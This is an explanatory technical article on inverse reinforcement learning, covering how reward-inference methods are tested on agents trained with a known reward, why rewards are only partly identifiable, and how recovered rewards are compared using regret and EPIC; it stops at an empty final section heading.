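# Testing inverse reinforcement learning on agents whose reward is known

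## Why test reward inference on agents whose reward is already known?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) tries to work out what an agent is trying to achieve from a record of its behaviour. The answer is a reward function, which assigns a number to each situation the agent can be in, or to each action it can take there, with higher numbers for better outcomes. Ordinary reinforcement learning works in the other direction, starting from a reward function and searching by trial and error for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. Russell (1998) posed the IRL problem in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, and Ng and Russell (2000) formalised it and gave three algorithms in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*.

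For most agents, nobody can check whether an inferred reward is correct. In their survey *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) describe the largest real-world application they know of, in which a team fitted a reward with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips in Google Maps. The fitted reward improved the quality of route recommendations by 16–24%, so it is clearly useful, but it is much harder to establish whether it is also what the drivers cared about. Drivers have no written reward function to compare it with, and they may not be maximising any single reward. The same difficulty arises with a foraging animal, or with a neural network that somebody else trained on an undisclosed objective.

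In a known-reward test, researchers choose a reward (the true reward) and train an agent on it. They hide this reward from the inference method, then compare it with the reward the method returns (the recovered reward). The test does not show whether the trained network actually pursues the reward it was trained on.

### A robot in a corridor

Nearly all of this work models the agent's environment as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function giving the probability of each next state after each action, a distribution over starting states, a reward function R, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means the next state depends only on the current state and action.

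In a simple example, a robot can move left or right in a corridor of three cells, with a charger in cell 3. It stays put if it pushes against an end wall. It earns 1 for every time step that it begins in cell 3 and nothing elsewhere. A policy π(a|s), such as "always move right", gives the probability of each action a in each state s. The return is the sum of the robot's rewards, with a reward t steps away multiplied by γᵗ. With γ = 0.9, a robot that stays in cell 3 forever has a return of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10.

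The value of a state under a policy is the return the agent can expect from that state if it follows the policy. If the robot always moves right, cell 3 has value 10, cell 2 has value 9 because the same rewards start one step later, and cell 1 has value 8.1. Q\*(s,a) is the expected return of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterward.

| Cell | Q\* of moving right | Q\* of moving left | Chance of moving right at β = 1 |
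|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.10 | 7.29 | 69% |
| 2 | 9.00 | 7.29 | 85% |
| 3 | 10.00 | 9.10 | 71% |

A perfect robot moves right every time. The last column belongs to a less reliable one, a Boltzmann-rational agent, whose policy is

π(a|s) = exp(β Q\*(s,a)) / Σ_b exp(β Q\*(s,b)),

where the sum runs over all available actions b. The rationality parameter β sets how sharply the agent distinguishes good actions from bad. At β = 0 the robot tosses a coin. At β = 3 it moves right from cell 2 more than 99% of the time. Costly mistakes are rarer than cheap ones, which is why the robot is most reliable in cell 2, where a wrong move loses the most.

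Many methods use a close relative of this formula, the soft-optimal policy. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set out both. A soft-optimal agent maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness in its own choices (measured by entropy), and its policy has the same form with a "soft" Q in place of Q\*:

Q_soft(s,a) = E[R(s,a,s′) + γ (1/β) log Σ_b exp(β Q_soft(s′,b))].

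Q\* assumes the agent acts optimally from the next step on, whereas Q_soft accounts for the agent's continuing randomness. Skalse and Abate give the example of a traveller who takes a direct train over a slightly faster route with several connections, because the other route is faster only if nothing goes wrong.

The randomness also has more than one possible source. The plain Boltzmann model treats it as error. Economists have estimated nearly the same equations since the 1980s under the name dynamic discrete choice, but they assume that people always choose the best option and respond to things the observer can't see. Rawat and Rust show that this assumption and the entropy bonus produce identical choice probabilities, so an observer can't tell from behaviour alone which one is right, but an experimenter who built the agent knows where its randomness comes from.

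### Three families of method

The inverse problem is to find the reward that best explains an agent's behaviour, given the MDP without its reward and either the agent's policy or a set of recorded trajectories (sequences of states and actions). Any method needs a behaviour model, which is an assumption about how the agent turns reward into action. It also needs a way to choose among candidate rewards, because many rewards explain the same behaviour equally well. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) describes the most degenerate case, a reward of zero everywhere, under which any behaviour is optimal.

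Ng and Russell's maximum margin method finds the reward that maximises the gap in Q between the observed action and the next best one, summed over all states. For a robot that always moves right, the true corridor reward gives gaps of 0.81, 1.71 and 0.90. Doubling the reward doubles every gap, so the search needs a limit on the reward's size. If rewards must lie between −1 and 1, the largest total comes from +1 in cell 3 and −1 in the other two. That is twice the true reward minus one, which leads to the same behaviour. Abbeel and Ng's *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004) treated the reward as a weighted sum of known features of the situation, a form that much later work kept. The margin approach handles noise poorly because it assumes the demonstration is clearly better than every alternative, and real demonstrations contain mistakes.

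Ziebart and colleagues introduced maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning in 2008. Suppose the only feature is whether the robot is in cell 3. The method starts with a trial weight on that feature, computes the soft-optimal policy, and checks how often that policy visits cell 3. If the observed robot went there more often, the method raises the weight, and it repeats these steps until the (discounted) visit counts agree. The resulting policy is the most random one that matches those counts, so it assumes as little as possible beyond the data. The same weights also make the observed actions as probable as possible, so researchers can treat the method as maximum likelihood estimation.

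Ramachandran and Amir's (2007) Bayesian method returns a probability distribution over rewards instead of a single reward. It starts with a prior over rewards and updates it on each observed action, using the Boltzmann formula as the likelihood (*Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards*, 2024). Suppose a charger is equally likely to be in cell 3 or cell 1, and β = 1. The robot steps right from cell 2. That step has probability 0.85 if the charger is in cell 3 and 0.15 if it is in cell 1, so the probability of cell 3 rises to 85%. A second such step raises it to 97%. With more than a handful of candidate rewards, the exact calculation becomes unwieldy, so in practice the method uses Markov chain Monte Carlo to draw random samples from the updated distribution.

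### How a test runs

Details differ from paper to paper, but the procedure is roughly this:

1. The experimenter chooses an environment and a true reward. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used randomly generated MDPs with 16 states and four actions for their simplest test, and paid a reward of 1 for any action taken from one particular state.
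2. The experimenter produces an agent for that reward. In a world of 16 states a computer can solve for the policy directly. In larger worlds the agent is a neural network that the experimenter trains by reinforcement learning.
3. The agent acts, and the experimenter records its states and actions without the rewards.
4. The inference method runs on that record and returns a reward.
5. The experimenter compares the recovered reward with the true one, either directly or through the behaviour it produces.

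When a method fails on human data, the cause could be the data, the behaviour model, the choice of features or the humans. Known-reward tests are attractive because the experimenter can change one of these and hold the rest fixed.

Test environments range from grids of a few cells to video games. Tucker, Gleave and Russell (2018) note in *Inverse reinforcement learning for video games* that an Atari game state contains 28,224 numbers after standard preprocessing, compared with 376 for a simulated humanoid, which is considered a hard control task. The planner, which turns the true reward into actions, can be exactly optimal, Boltzmann-rational with a chosen β, or deliberately flawed.

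The amount of data matters too. Two of Ng and Russell's three algorithms start from the complete policy, which no observer of a real agent has. The third works from a finite set of trajectories. Tucker and colleagues used eight trajectories.

The experimenter can also give the method information besides behaviour, such as the transition function, the discount factor, the relevant features, the correct behaviour model and even the value of β. Classic maximum entropy IRL needs a full list of states and their transition probabilities, while Fu and colleagues' method needs only the ability to run trial policies in the environment. A method that is given most of this information faces a much easier problem than anyone studying a person or an unfamiliar network, so a good score means little unless one knows what the method was given.

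### From small grids to language models

In 2000, Ng and Russell demonstrated their algorithms on simple problems. In a small enough world, the experimenter can compute the agent's behaviour directly from the behaviour model, so the two match exactly. Later tests used deep reinforcement learning, which trains neural networks as policies and doesn't guarantee an exact match. Fu and colleagues trained their demonstrators on the true reward in simulated control tasks, and Tucker and colleagues did the same for two video games. A network trained this way only approximates the best policy, so part of any error in the recovered reward may come from the agent rather than the inference.

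*Insights from the Inverse* (2024) then applied IRL to language models to infer the implicit rewards behind their outputs. Developers commonly tune these models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a second network, the reward model, learns from people's comparisons to score responses, and the language model is then trained to score well. In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) reconstructed a reward from a model's responses before and after this tuning, without access to the reward model, and then compared the result with that reward model. The true reward here is a neural network with quirks of its own, and each "action" is a whole written response, so the reward is harder to write down than "1 in cell 3".

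### Two uses for a recovered reward

People recover rewards either to train a new agent, such as a robot that should do what a human demonstrator did, or to understand the agent they are observing. Ng and Russell had both uses in mind. Skalse and Abate stress that these uses have different requirements. Capturing the observed agent's real aims is essential for understanding it, but matters little for imitation as long as the recovered reward helps the new agent behave well.

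Researchers often test only the first use. Tucker and colleagues judged their method by how much true reward the resulting policy earned. The policy came close to the demonstrator's score in Catcher, a simple game of catching falling blocks, but fell far short in the racing game Enduro, where the demonstrator scored over 400 points. Since the method learned reward and policy together, the poor Enduro score can't be traced to one or the other. More recently, *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (2026) reported "reward recovery" on a maze task and a robot kitchen as success rates and completed subtasks, which measure control. By contrast, *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) plotted the learned reward against the true one for every state-action pair, which tests the second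 use much more directly.

A method can get a perfect score of the first kind without learning anything about the agent's aims. Rawat and Rust describe one that sets the reward of each action to the logarithm of the probability that the agent takes it. A soft-optimal agent (with β = 1) trained on this reward reproduces the observed behaviour exactly. For the corridor robot in the table, this gives a reward of about −0.17 for moving right from cell 2 and −1.88 for moving left, with similar pairs in the other cells. These rewards reflect how often the robot makes each move, but they don't show that the charger is in cell 3.

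Suppose someone swaps the robot's controls, so that the "right" command moves it left. An agent retrained on the true reward learns the new controls and heads for the charger, but one retrained on the logarithms keeps issuing the "right" command with the same probabilities and so spends most of its time at the wrong end of the corridor.

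## Which reward functions lead to the same behaviour?

The log-probabilities are only one of infinitely many rewards that fit the corridor robot's behaviour. Some of the others differ from the true reward in ways that never affect behaviour, such as giving 100 for the charger instead of 1. Others lead to the same behaviour in this corridor but to different behaviour somewhere else. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call the first kind of ambiguity representational and the second experimental, because a well-chosen further experiment could resolve it.

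### Zero, scale and constants

More experiments can't rule out a reward of zero for an agent that always picks an optimal action because, as Amin and Singh point out, anything the agent does in a new environment is also optimal under zero reward. To rule it out, we have to assume something about how the agent chooses between equally good actions. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) consider an agent that takes every optimal action at least some of the time. With zero reward, this agent would sometimes take every action, so if it never moves left, its reward isn't zero. A Boltzmann-rational agent with zero reward would choose each action with equal probability, so if such a robot moves right 85% of the time from cell 2, its reward isn't zero either.

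Multiplying the reward by a positive number multiplies every return by that number, so the best action stays best. But it changes how likely a Boltzmann-rational agent is to choose each action. If the charger gave a reward of 2 instead of 1, the robot in cell 2 would move right 97% of the time. Doubling β has the same effect, so the scale of the reward can be inferred from behaviour only if the experimenter supplies β.

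If a task never ends, adding a constant c to every reward adds c/(1 − γ) to every return, whatever the agent does, so the best behaviour stays the same. If the episode ends when the agent reaches a goal, a bonus of 1 per step gives the agent a reason to delay reaching it.

### Potential shaping

A much larger family of changes comes from potential shaping. Choose any function Φ that assigns a number, called a potential, to each state (with zero for states that end the episode). The shaped reward is

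R′(s,a,s′) = R(s,a,s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Ng, Harada and Russell introduced potential-based reward shaping in 1999 in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* and proved that it preserves the optimal policy. Engineers use it to speed up training by choosing potentials that reward the agent for getting closer to the goal.

The proof is short. Along a path s₀, s₁, s₂, …, the extra terms add up to

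[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀).

Every later potential is added once and subtracted once, and the remaining term, γⁿΦ(sₙ), shrinks to zero. Every path from the same state therefore loses the same amount, Φ(s), so Q′(s,a) = Q(s,a) − Φ(s) for every action and the ranking of actions doesn't change. In the Boltzmann formula, the factor exp(−βΦ(s)) appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels.

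For a soft-optimal agent, Q_soft(s,a) − Φ(s) solves the recursive equation for the new reward. The "log Σ exp" term for the next state falls by Φ(s′), and after discounting this cancels the γΦ(s′) that shaping added, leaving −Φ(s) on both sides. The equation has only one solution, so this is the new soft Q, and Φ(s) again cancels when the policy is computed. Adding a constant to the reward is the special case in which Φ is the same in every state.

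Shaping can make a reward unrecognisable. In the corridor, let Φ be the value of each cell, which is 8.1, 9 and 10 for cells 1, 2 and 3. The shaped reward is then 0 for every move to the right, and −0.81, −1.71 and −0.90 for moving left from cells 1, 2 and 3. This reward penalises moving left and doesn't refer to the charger, yet the robot chooses each move with the same probability as under the original reward.

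### How much the agent's mistakes give away

Ng, Harada and Russell also showed that shaping and positive scaling are the only changes to a reward function that preserve optimal behaviour in every environment. Inference methods are usually applied to data from just one environment, where more changes preserve it, and Skalse and colleagues work out exactly which ones.

One of them, called S′-redistribution, concerns rewards that depend on where the agent lands. Suppose a slippery floor means that a step right from cell 2 succeeds only half the time. A reward of 1 for the attempt is then equivalent to a reward of 2 for success and 0 for failure, because only the average reward matters. Transitions that never happen can have any reward.

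For a Boltzmann-rational agent with a known β, two rewards produce the same policy if and only if some combination of shaping and redistribution turns one into the other. Skalse and colleagues prove the same for the maximum causal entropy agent, also called the soft-optimal agent.

An agent that never errs leaves far more open. Pick any function Ψ(s) to play the part of the value function. A reward R′ fits if, for every state and action,

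E[R′(s,a,s′) + γΨ(s′)] ≤ Ψ(s),

with equality exactly when the action is one of the best. It doesn't matter how far the other actions fall short. The charge for moving left from cell 2 could be 0.01 or 1,000 instead of 1.71, and a perfect robot would still always move right. A noisy robot reveals the size of the gap through how often it slips.

| Change to the true reward | Agent that always picks a best action | Boltzmann-rational or soft-optimal agent, β known |
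|---|---|---|
| Replace it with zero | Fits, unless the agent is sure to try every best action | Fits only if the agent chooses at random |
| Multiply it by 2 | Same behaviour | Different behaviour |
| Add a constant (no end states) | Same behaviour | Same behaviour |
| Potential shaping | Same behaviour | Same behaviour |
| Make a bad action worse | Same behaviour | Different behaviour |
| Change the reward of an impossible transition | Same behaviour | Same behaviour |

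Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, write down every reward that fits a given soft-optimal policy. For rewards that depend on the state and action, they are

r(s,a) = (1/β) log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ E[v(s′)],

where v can be any function of the state. Whichever v one picks turns out to be the agent's soft value function under that reward. Setting v to zero gives the log-probabilities again. The corridor has six state-action pairs and so six unknown rewards. The policy supplies one independent probability per cell, which leaves three numbers free, one for each cell. Economists had reached this result earlier, and *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) credits it to Magnac and Thesmar (2002) as well as to Cao and colleagues. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends it to continuous states and actions.

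All of this assumes unlimited data. Real recordings add more ambiguity, because a perfect robot that starts in cell 2 never visits cell 1, and the reward there could be anything too small to make it go there. Rare mistakes are also hard to measure. At β = 3, the robot moves left from cell 2 about once in 170 visits, and the observer needs to see enough of those mistakes to estimate the gap. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026), which infers the reward of one player in a game, cites error bounds for exact recovery that grow as the rarest action gets rarer. It therefore aims only for a reward that approximately preserves the player's best responses.

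### Swapping where the actions lead

This ambiguity does little harm to someone who only wants to train a new agent in the same environment. Skalse and colleagues show that any reward consistent with the behaviour of a Boltzmann-rational or soft-optimal agent has the same optimal policies as the true reward. The ambiguity starts to matter when the environment changes.

In a simple example, an agent makes one choice from the start state, and the episode then ends. Going right leads to G, which gives a reward of 1, and going left leads to L, which gives a reward of 0. A Boltzmann-rational agent with β = 1 goes right with probability e/(e + 1), or 73.1%.

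A different reward gives −0.313 for choosing right and −1.313 for choosing left, wherever those choices lead. These values are the logarithms of 0.731 and 0.269. They also differ by 1, so the agent again goes right 73.1% of the time, and no amount of data from this set-up can distinguish the two rewards.

Swapping the destinations makes "right" lead to L and "left" lead to G. An agent retrained on the true reward then goes left 73.1% of the time, so it reaches G as often as before. An agent retrained on the action reward still goes right 73.1% of the time, so it reaches G only 26.9% of the time.

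The agent fails after the swap because the rewards are attached to actions. Shaping alone would not cause this. Setting Φ to 1.313 at the start and 0 at G and L subtracts 1.313 from both payoffs, which gives the numbers above. If those numbers stayed attached to the destinations (−0.313 for reaching G and −1.313 for reaching L), the agent would still find G after the swap. In the original set-up "right" never led to L, so the data don't constrain the reward for going right and reaching L.

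Shaping makes this worse in longer tasks. Fu and colleagues point out that a reward written for each state and action can't directly include Φ(s′), the potential of the next state. It has to use the potential of the state that the action led to under the original dynamics, which is out of date once the dynamics change. The penalties for moving left in the corridor have this problem, so if someone swaps the robot's controls and retrains it, they mislead it in the same way as the log-probabilities.

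### Picking one reward or reporting all of them

The oldest response is to use a rule, such as Ng and Russell's maximum margin, to pick one reward from the set that leads to the same behaviour. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) adds a normalisation constraint that leaves exactly one possible reward, and *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) favours rewards with a sparse or low-rank structure. Such rules make the answer unique, but it is correct only if the true reward happens to satisfy the rule.

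Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, estimate the whole set instead, which they call the feasible reward set. They assume an agent that always picks a best action in a task of H steps, with rewards between −1 and 1. A reward is feasible if and only if one can write it, at each step h, as

r_h(s,a) = V_h(s) − E[V_{h+1}(s′)] − A_h(s,a),

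where V is any function of the state that ends at zero, and A is a penalty of any non-negative size that applies only to actions the agent never takes. It makes no difference whether the agent takes an action 5% or 95% of the time, since a perfect agent takes it at all only if it is optimal.

The set is stable, in the sense that a small error in the estimated dynamics moves it only slightly. To measure this, Metelli and colleagues find the reward in either set that lies furthest from anything in the other. They also prove how much data the task needs. With S states and A actions, an error of at most ε and a failure probability of at most δ, the number of samples grows as

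(H³SA/ε²)(log(1/δ) + S).

Doubling the length of the task therefore takes about eight times as many samples, and halving the allowed error takes four times as many. These figures rest on the generous assumption that the method can query the environment and the agent in any state. *Reward Compatibility* (2025) notes that, with only a fixed set of recordings, the method can realistically aim to find only a smaller set inside the feasible set and a larger set around it.

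Reporting the full set of reward functions that fit the behaviour is honest, but it doesn't remove any ambiguity. The set always includes the reward function that is zero everywhere. In a test with a known reward, the set should also include the true reward, but a very large set can pass that check while giving almost no information about the agent.

### Restricting the reward to states

Many researchers narrow the set by assuming that the reward depends only on the state. In the corridor this works remarkably well. If the two moves from a cell pay the same, any gap between them must come from where they lead:

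Q\*(s,right) − Q\*(s,left) = γ[V\*(cell to the right) − V\*(cell to the left)],

where an end wall counts as leading back to the same cell. At β = 1 this gap equals the logarithm of the odds of moving right, so it can be read off the robot's choices. The gaps are 0.81, 1.71 and 0.90. Dividing by γ = 0.9 shows that cell 2 is worth 0.9 more than cell 1, and cell 3 is worth 1.9 more than cell 1. The reward in a cell is its value minus γ times the value of the best cell the robot can move to. If cell 1 has an unknown value x, the three rewards come out as 0.1x − 0.81, 0.1x − 0.81 and 0.1x + 0.19. Cell 3 pays exactly 1 more than the others whatever x is, and only a constant is missing.

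Fu and colleagues give a general version for soft-optimal agents. Their theorem requires that the true reward is state-only and that the environment is "decomposable", meaning that all its states are linked. Two states are linked if the agent could reach either of them in one step from the same state, and if A is linked to B and B to C, then A is also linked to C. Under these conditions, any state-only reward that reproduces the agent's behaviour equals the true reward plus a constant, so it gives the right behaviour under any dynamics. Their method returned such a reward on the random 16-state problems when they restricted it to state-only rewards.

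The corridor meets the condition, since the robot can go from cell 1 to cells 1 or 2 and from cell 2 to cells 1 or 3. A world that alternates strictly between morning and evening states fails it, because a bonus of 1 every morning and a penalty of 1/γ every evening cancel out and don't affect behaviour. The single-choice example also fails, because nothing leads back to the start state and the reward there could be anything.

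Cao and colleagues found the theorem imprecise about the role of actions. If an agent has only one available action, observing it gives no information about its reward, even if all the states are linked. Their corrected version applies when transitions are deterministic, or when each state has at least as many actions with linearly independent transition probabilities as it has possible next states. In those cases, decomposability is necessary and sufficient for recovering the reward up to a constant.

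Fu and colleagues also state a converse, that only a state-only reward gives the right behaviour under every possible dynamics. Their proof uses a swap much like the one above, and it does rule out rewards that depend on the action. The theorem as written also excludes rewards that depend on the next state, which seems wrong. A shaped reward that computes its Φ(s′) term from the actual next state is not state-only, but by the telescoping argument it gives the right behaviour in every environment.

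The main weakness of this approach is that it assumes the true reward depends only on the state. Many agents' rewards also depend on their actions, for instance because moving uses energy. Cao and colleagues show how to partly check this assumption. In the corridor, if the reward depends only on the state, the gaps for cells 1 and 3 must add up to the gap for cell 2, and they do, since 0.81 + 0.90 = 1.71. If the robot also lost 0.5 reward for each move left, the gaps would be 1.31, 2.21 and 1.40, which don't add up, so no state-only reward would fit. But a robot whose reward penalised moving left by 0.81, 1.71 and 0.90 in cells 1, 2 and 3 would pass the check, even though that reward depends on its actions.

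Requiring the reward to depend only on the state can also make the feasible set sensitive to small errors in the estimated dynamics. Suppose one action leads to state X with probability 0.501 and otherwise to state Y, another leads to each with equal probability, and the agent prefers the first. The agent must then like X at least as much as Y. An observer who estimates 0.499 instead of 0.501 concludes the opposite. Metelli and colleagues use a similar example to show that the feasible set can change by a fixed distance however small the error in the dynamics. If the reward could also depend on the action, the observer could attribute the preference to the action itself, and the set would barely change.

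### Watching the agent in more than one environment

Observing the agent again under different conditions adds information instead of assumptions. In the single-choice example, one observation after the swap is enough to reject the action reward, under which the agent would keep going right.

Amin and Singh show that an experimenter who can set the dynamics at will can work out where each state's reward lies between the lowest and the highest, assuming that reward depends only on the state and the agent always picks a best action. The experimenter first offers choices between pairs of states, where one action stays put and the other switches to the partner state. One environment can test many pairs at once, so each round halves the number of candidates for the best state, and a similar search finds the worst. The experimenter then offers the agent a choice between each remaining state and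 a gamble on the best and worst states, adjusting the odds until the agent is indifferent. If the agent is indifferent between a state and a gamble with a 70% chance of the best state and a 30% chance of the worst, that state's reward is 70% of the way from the lowest reward to the highest.

The number of environments needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of states divided by the allowed error. For 100 states and an error of 0.01, about 20 environments would be enough. Only the reward's scale and a constant remain unknown, with the usual exception that an agent with no preferences can behave as if it had some.

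Experimenters don't have this much control over most agents, so Amin and Singh also tried mazes in which the experimenter could only move walls. The true reward was 10 in one cell of a 10 × 10 grid, 1 in five others and 0 elsewhere. With a single maze, even the best of more than a thousand combinations of maze and method setting misestimated at least one cell's reward by more than 5. They propose choosing each further maze to rule out the most remaining reward functions in the worst case. Amin, Jiang and Singh developed the approach further in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), aiming to generalise to new tasks.

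Cao and colleagues need only two environments and allow rewards that depend on the action. They assume soft-optimal agents with the same reward and a known β. Each policy alone determines the reward except for one free number per state. Requiring both policies to imply the same reward for every state and action usually gives more equations than unknowns. If these equations determine the free numbers up to constants, the reward is known up to a constant. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) states the condition in terms of shaping. Identification fails if shaping with one potential in the first environment and another in the second can turn the true reward into the same wrong one.

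*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) turns this into a rank test that a computer can run. Each action a has a block [I − γ₁T₁(a), I − γ₂T₂(a)], where T₁(a) and T₂(a) are the matrices of transition probabilities in the two environments. Stacking the blocks for all the actions gives a single matrix, and the reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if that matrix has rank 2S − 1, where S is the number of states. For the three-cell corridor, with normal controls in one environment and swapped controls in the other, the rank is 5, so the reward is identifiable up to a constant.

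The two environments can have the same dynamics if the agents discount the future differently. The agents then give different weight to later rewards, which helps separate an action's immediate reward from the rewards that follow it. Rolland and colleagues prove that two such agents are enough to identify the reward exactly when one agent would be enough to identify a state-only reward. Observing two robots with different discount factors in the same corridor would therefore identify the reward even if it depends on the action.

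Rolland and colleagues tested this with rewards they had chosen themselves. In 100 random problems with 18 states and five actions, the matrix always had the required rank of 35. In a grid of 100 cells, they recovered the true reward up to a constant by comparing a world where 40% of moves went astray with one where 20% did. Changing only the discount factor also worked. However, they gave the method the agents' optimal policies. Small errors in estimated transition probabilities can also change a matrix's rank, so they derive a safety margin for estimated dynamics.

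Some ambiguity remains however many environments are used. If part of the state changes by itself, like the weather, an agent may get more reward on sunny days without ever acting differently. Rolland and colleagues prove that the reward is then never identifiable, even up to a constant. In a model of a firm that decides how much to invest while its productivity drifts, the rank was 552, short of the 799 needed for identification. They then specified that the reward was a weighted sum of three known quantities: sales, remaining capital and investment. The method now recovered the reward exactly, including the constant, but it had to find only three weights instead of 8,000 separate rewards.

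## How is a recovered reward compared with the true one?

The obvious score for a known-reward test, the size of the difference between the two rewards, gives absurd results in the corridor. The true reward and its shaped version, the penalties for moving left, lead to the same behaviour. The distance between them, calculated as the square root of the summed squared differences over the six possible moves, is 2.86. Flipping the sign of the true reward makes the robot avoid the charger, yet the flipped reward is only 2.83 from the true one.

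Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) point out in *STARC* that this problem can be arbitrarily severe. Multiplying a reward by a huge number can move it any distance from the original without changing how it ranks policies. A tiny reward and its negative are almost the same distance-wise, yet they favour opposite policies. Correlation ignores scale and added constants, but shaping can still give equivalent rewards a low correlation. Across the six moves, the correlation between the true corridor reward and the penalties is only 0.13.

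### Retraining

Most researchers compare behaviour rather than the reward functions themselves. They train a new policy on the recovered reward and measure how much true reward it collects. The policy's regret is how much less true reward it collects than the best possible policy would. A regret of 5 is trivial if returns can vary by 1,000 but serious if they can vary by only 6, so Skalse and colleagues divide regret by the gap between the best and worst possible returns.

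When the retrained policy does badly, the fault may lie in the recovered reward or in the training. In *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) call it a false negative when the reward is right but the learning algorithm fails to optimise it. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022) show how large this effect can be in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*. Their agent had to reach a goal while dodging bouncing balls. Policies trained on the true reward earned an average of 9.6 per episode, while those trained on a shaped version of it earned 12.0. The two rewards have the same optimal policies, so the gap comes from the training, but a comparison based on retrained policies would still rate the true reward below the shaped one.

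Retraining can also make a wrong reward look correct. In an example from Gleave and colleagues, an agent can reach A, B or C. The true reward ranks them in that order, but the recovered reward ranks them A, C, B. The retrained agent goes to A, so its regret is zero. The error only shows if A becomes unreachable and the agent goes to C, the worst of the three.

Comparing rewards by training policies on them is also slow. Gleave and colleagues took about four hours to train policies for five rewards, with three random seeds each, in a simple task where a point moves along a line. A quick version of their alternative measure made all 25 pairwise comparisons in 17 seconds.

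### EPIC

That measure is the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC) distance, which compares two rewards without training a policy. It first removes shaping by putting each reward into a standard, or canonical, form:

C(R)(s,a,s′) = R(s,a,s′) + E[γR(s′,A,S′) − R(s,A,S′) − γR(S,A,S′)].

Here S and S′ are random states and A is a random action, all independent. Shaping lowers both R(s,a,s′) and the average reward for leaving s by Φ(s), so subtracting that average cancels the change. The term for leaving s′ cancels γΦ(s′) in the same way, and the final term removes the remaining constants.

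For the robot's move from cell 2 to cell 3, with all cells equally likely, the formula gives 0 + 0.9 − 0 − 0.3 = 0.6 for the true reward and 0 − 0.783 + 0.87 + 0.513 = 0.6 for the shaped reward. The two results match only if the shaped reward uses the potential of the cell the robot actually reaches.

EPIC then correlates the two canonical rewards over a sample of transitions, which Gleave and colleagues call the coverage distribution. It converts the correlation ρ into a Pearson distance:

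D = √((1 − ρ)/2).

Rewards that differ only by shaping and positive scaling are at distance 0. Uncorrelated rewards are at about 0.71, and opposite ones at 1.

Gleave and colleagues illustrate this with four rewards in a 3 × 3 grid. "Sparse" and "Dense" are at distance 0 because one is a shaped and rescaled version of the other, although they look quite different. "Path" and "Cliff" are at distance 0.27, a correlation of about 0.85, even though they share an optimal policy when every move succeeds. If the agent can slip, the best policy for Cliff takes the top row, despite a penalty of 1, because the middle row runs alongside a cliff with a penalty of 4. The best policy for Path stays in the middle row. Retraining in the grid without slipping would show no difference between the two rewards.

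The EPIC distance also gives an upper bound on regret, the true reward lost by optimising the recovered reward. Regret is at most the distance, times the overall size of the true reward, times 16/(1 − γ), times a factor K that is large when the sample contains too few of the transitions that the two optimal policies make. The bound also holds in environments with different dynamics, provided the sample covers what happens there, whereas retraining in one environment gives no guarantee about others. The bound is loose because 16/(1 − γ) is 1,600 at γ = 0.99, while no policy can collect more than 100 times the largest single reward, so it is usually informative only when the distance is very small.

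A simpler option is to correlate episode returns, as researchers do informally when they plot one return against the other. Shaping shifts each return by −Φ(s₀), so it doesn't change the correlation if every episode starts in the same state. If the starting state varies, a large enough potential can push the correlation close to 1 or −1, whatever the original rewards were. In the task with a point on a line, the distance between two equivalent rewards was 0.56 with this method and less than 0.001 with EPIC.

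### What the sample leaves out

The EPIC distance can depend heavily on which transitions are used. Suppose we attach the corridor's penalties to the "left" command, wherever it leads. These penalties mislead the robot once someone swaps its controls, so they shouldn't count as equivalent to the true reward. Their distance from the true reward is 0.26 over the six moves possible in the corridor, and 0.66 over all conceivable jumps between cells, including teleporting from cell 1 to cell 3.

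Gleave and colleagues designed a reward called "Mirage" to exploit this dependence. In their PointMaze task, a point must steer around a wall to reach a goal. Mirage is identical to the true reward except near one distant spot, where it is higher than at the goal. Policies trained on Mirage scored −30.4, compared with −5.2 for policies trained on the true reward.

Random behaviour seldom reaches the mirage, so Mirage's EPIC distance from the true reward was only 0.017 in that case, with a 95% interval from 0.003 to 0.035. A harmless reward, which a network had learned by regression on the true reward's values, was twice as far away at 0.036, though policies trained on it scored −5.5. Expert behaviour goes straight to the goal, and it gave Mirage an even smaller distance of 0.00005. When behaviour switched between expert and random, the agent got around the wall and then wandered, which raised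 Mirage's distance to 0.397, while that of the harmless reward was 0.026.

Gleave and colleagues sensibly recommend broad coverage of plausible transitions, but they knew where the mirage was, and someone testing an unfamiliar recovered reward would not know where to look for one. Retraining has an advantage because the learning algorithm searches for high reward, and in this case it found the mirage. The two measures are good at catching different faults, which is a reason to report both.

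### DARD and impossible transitions

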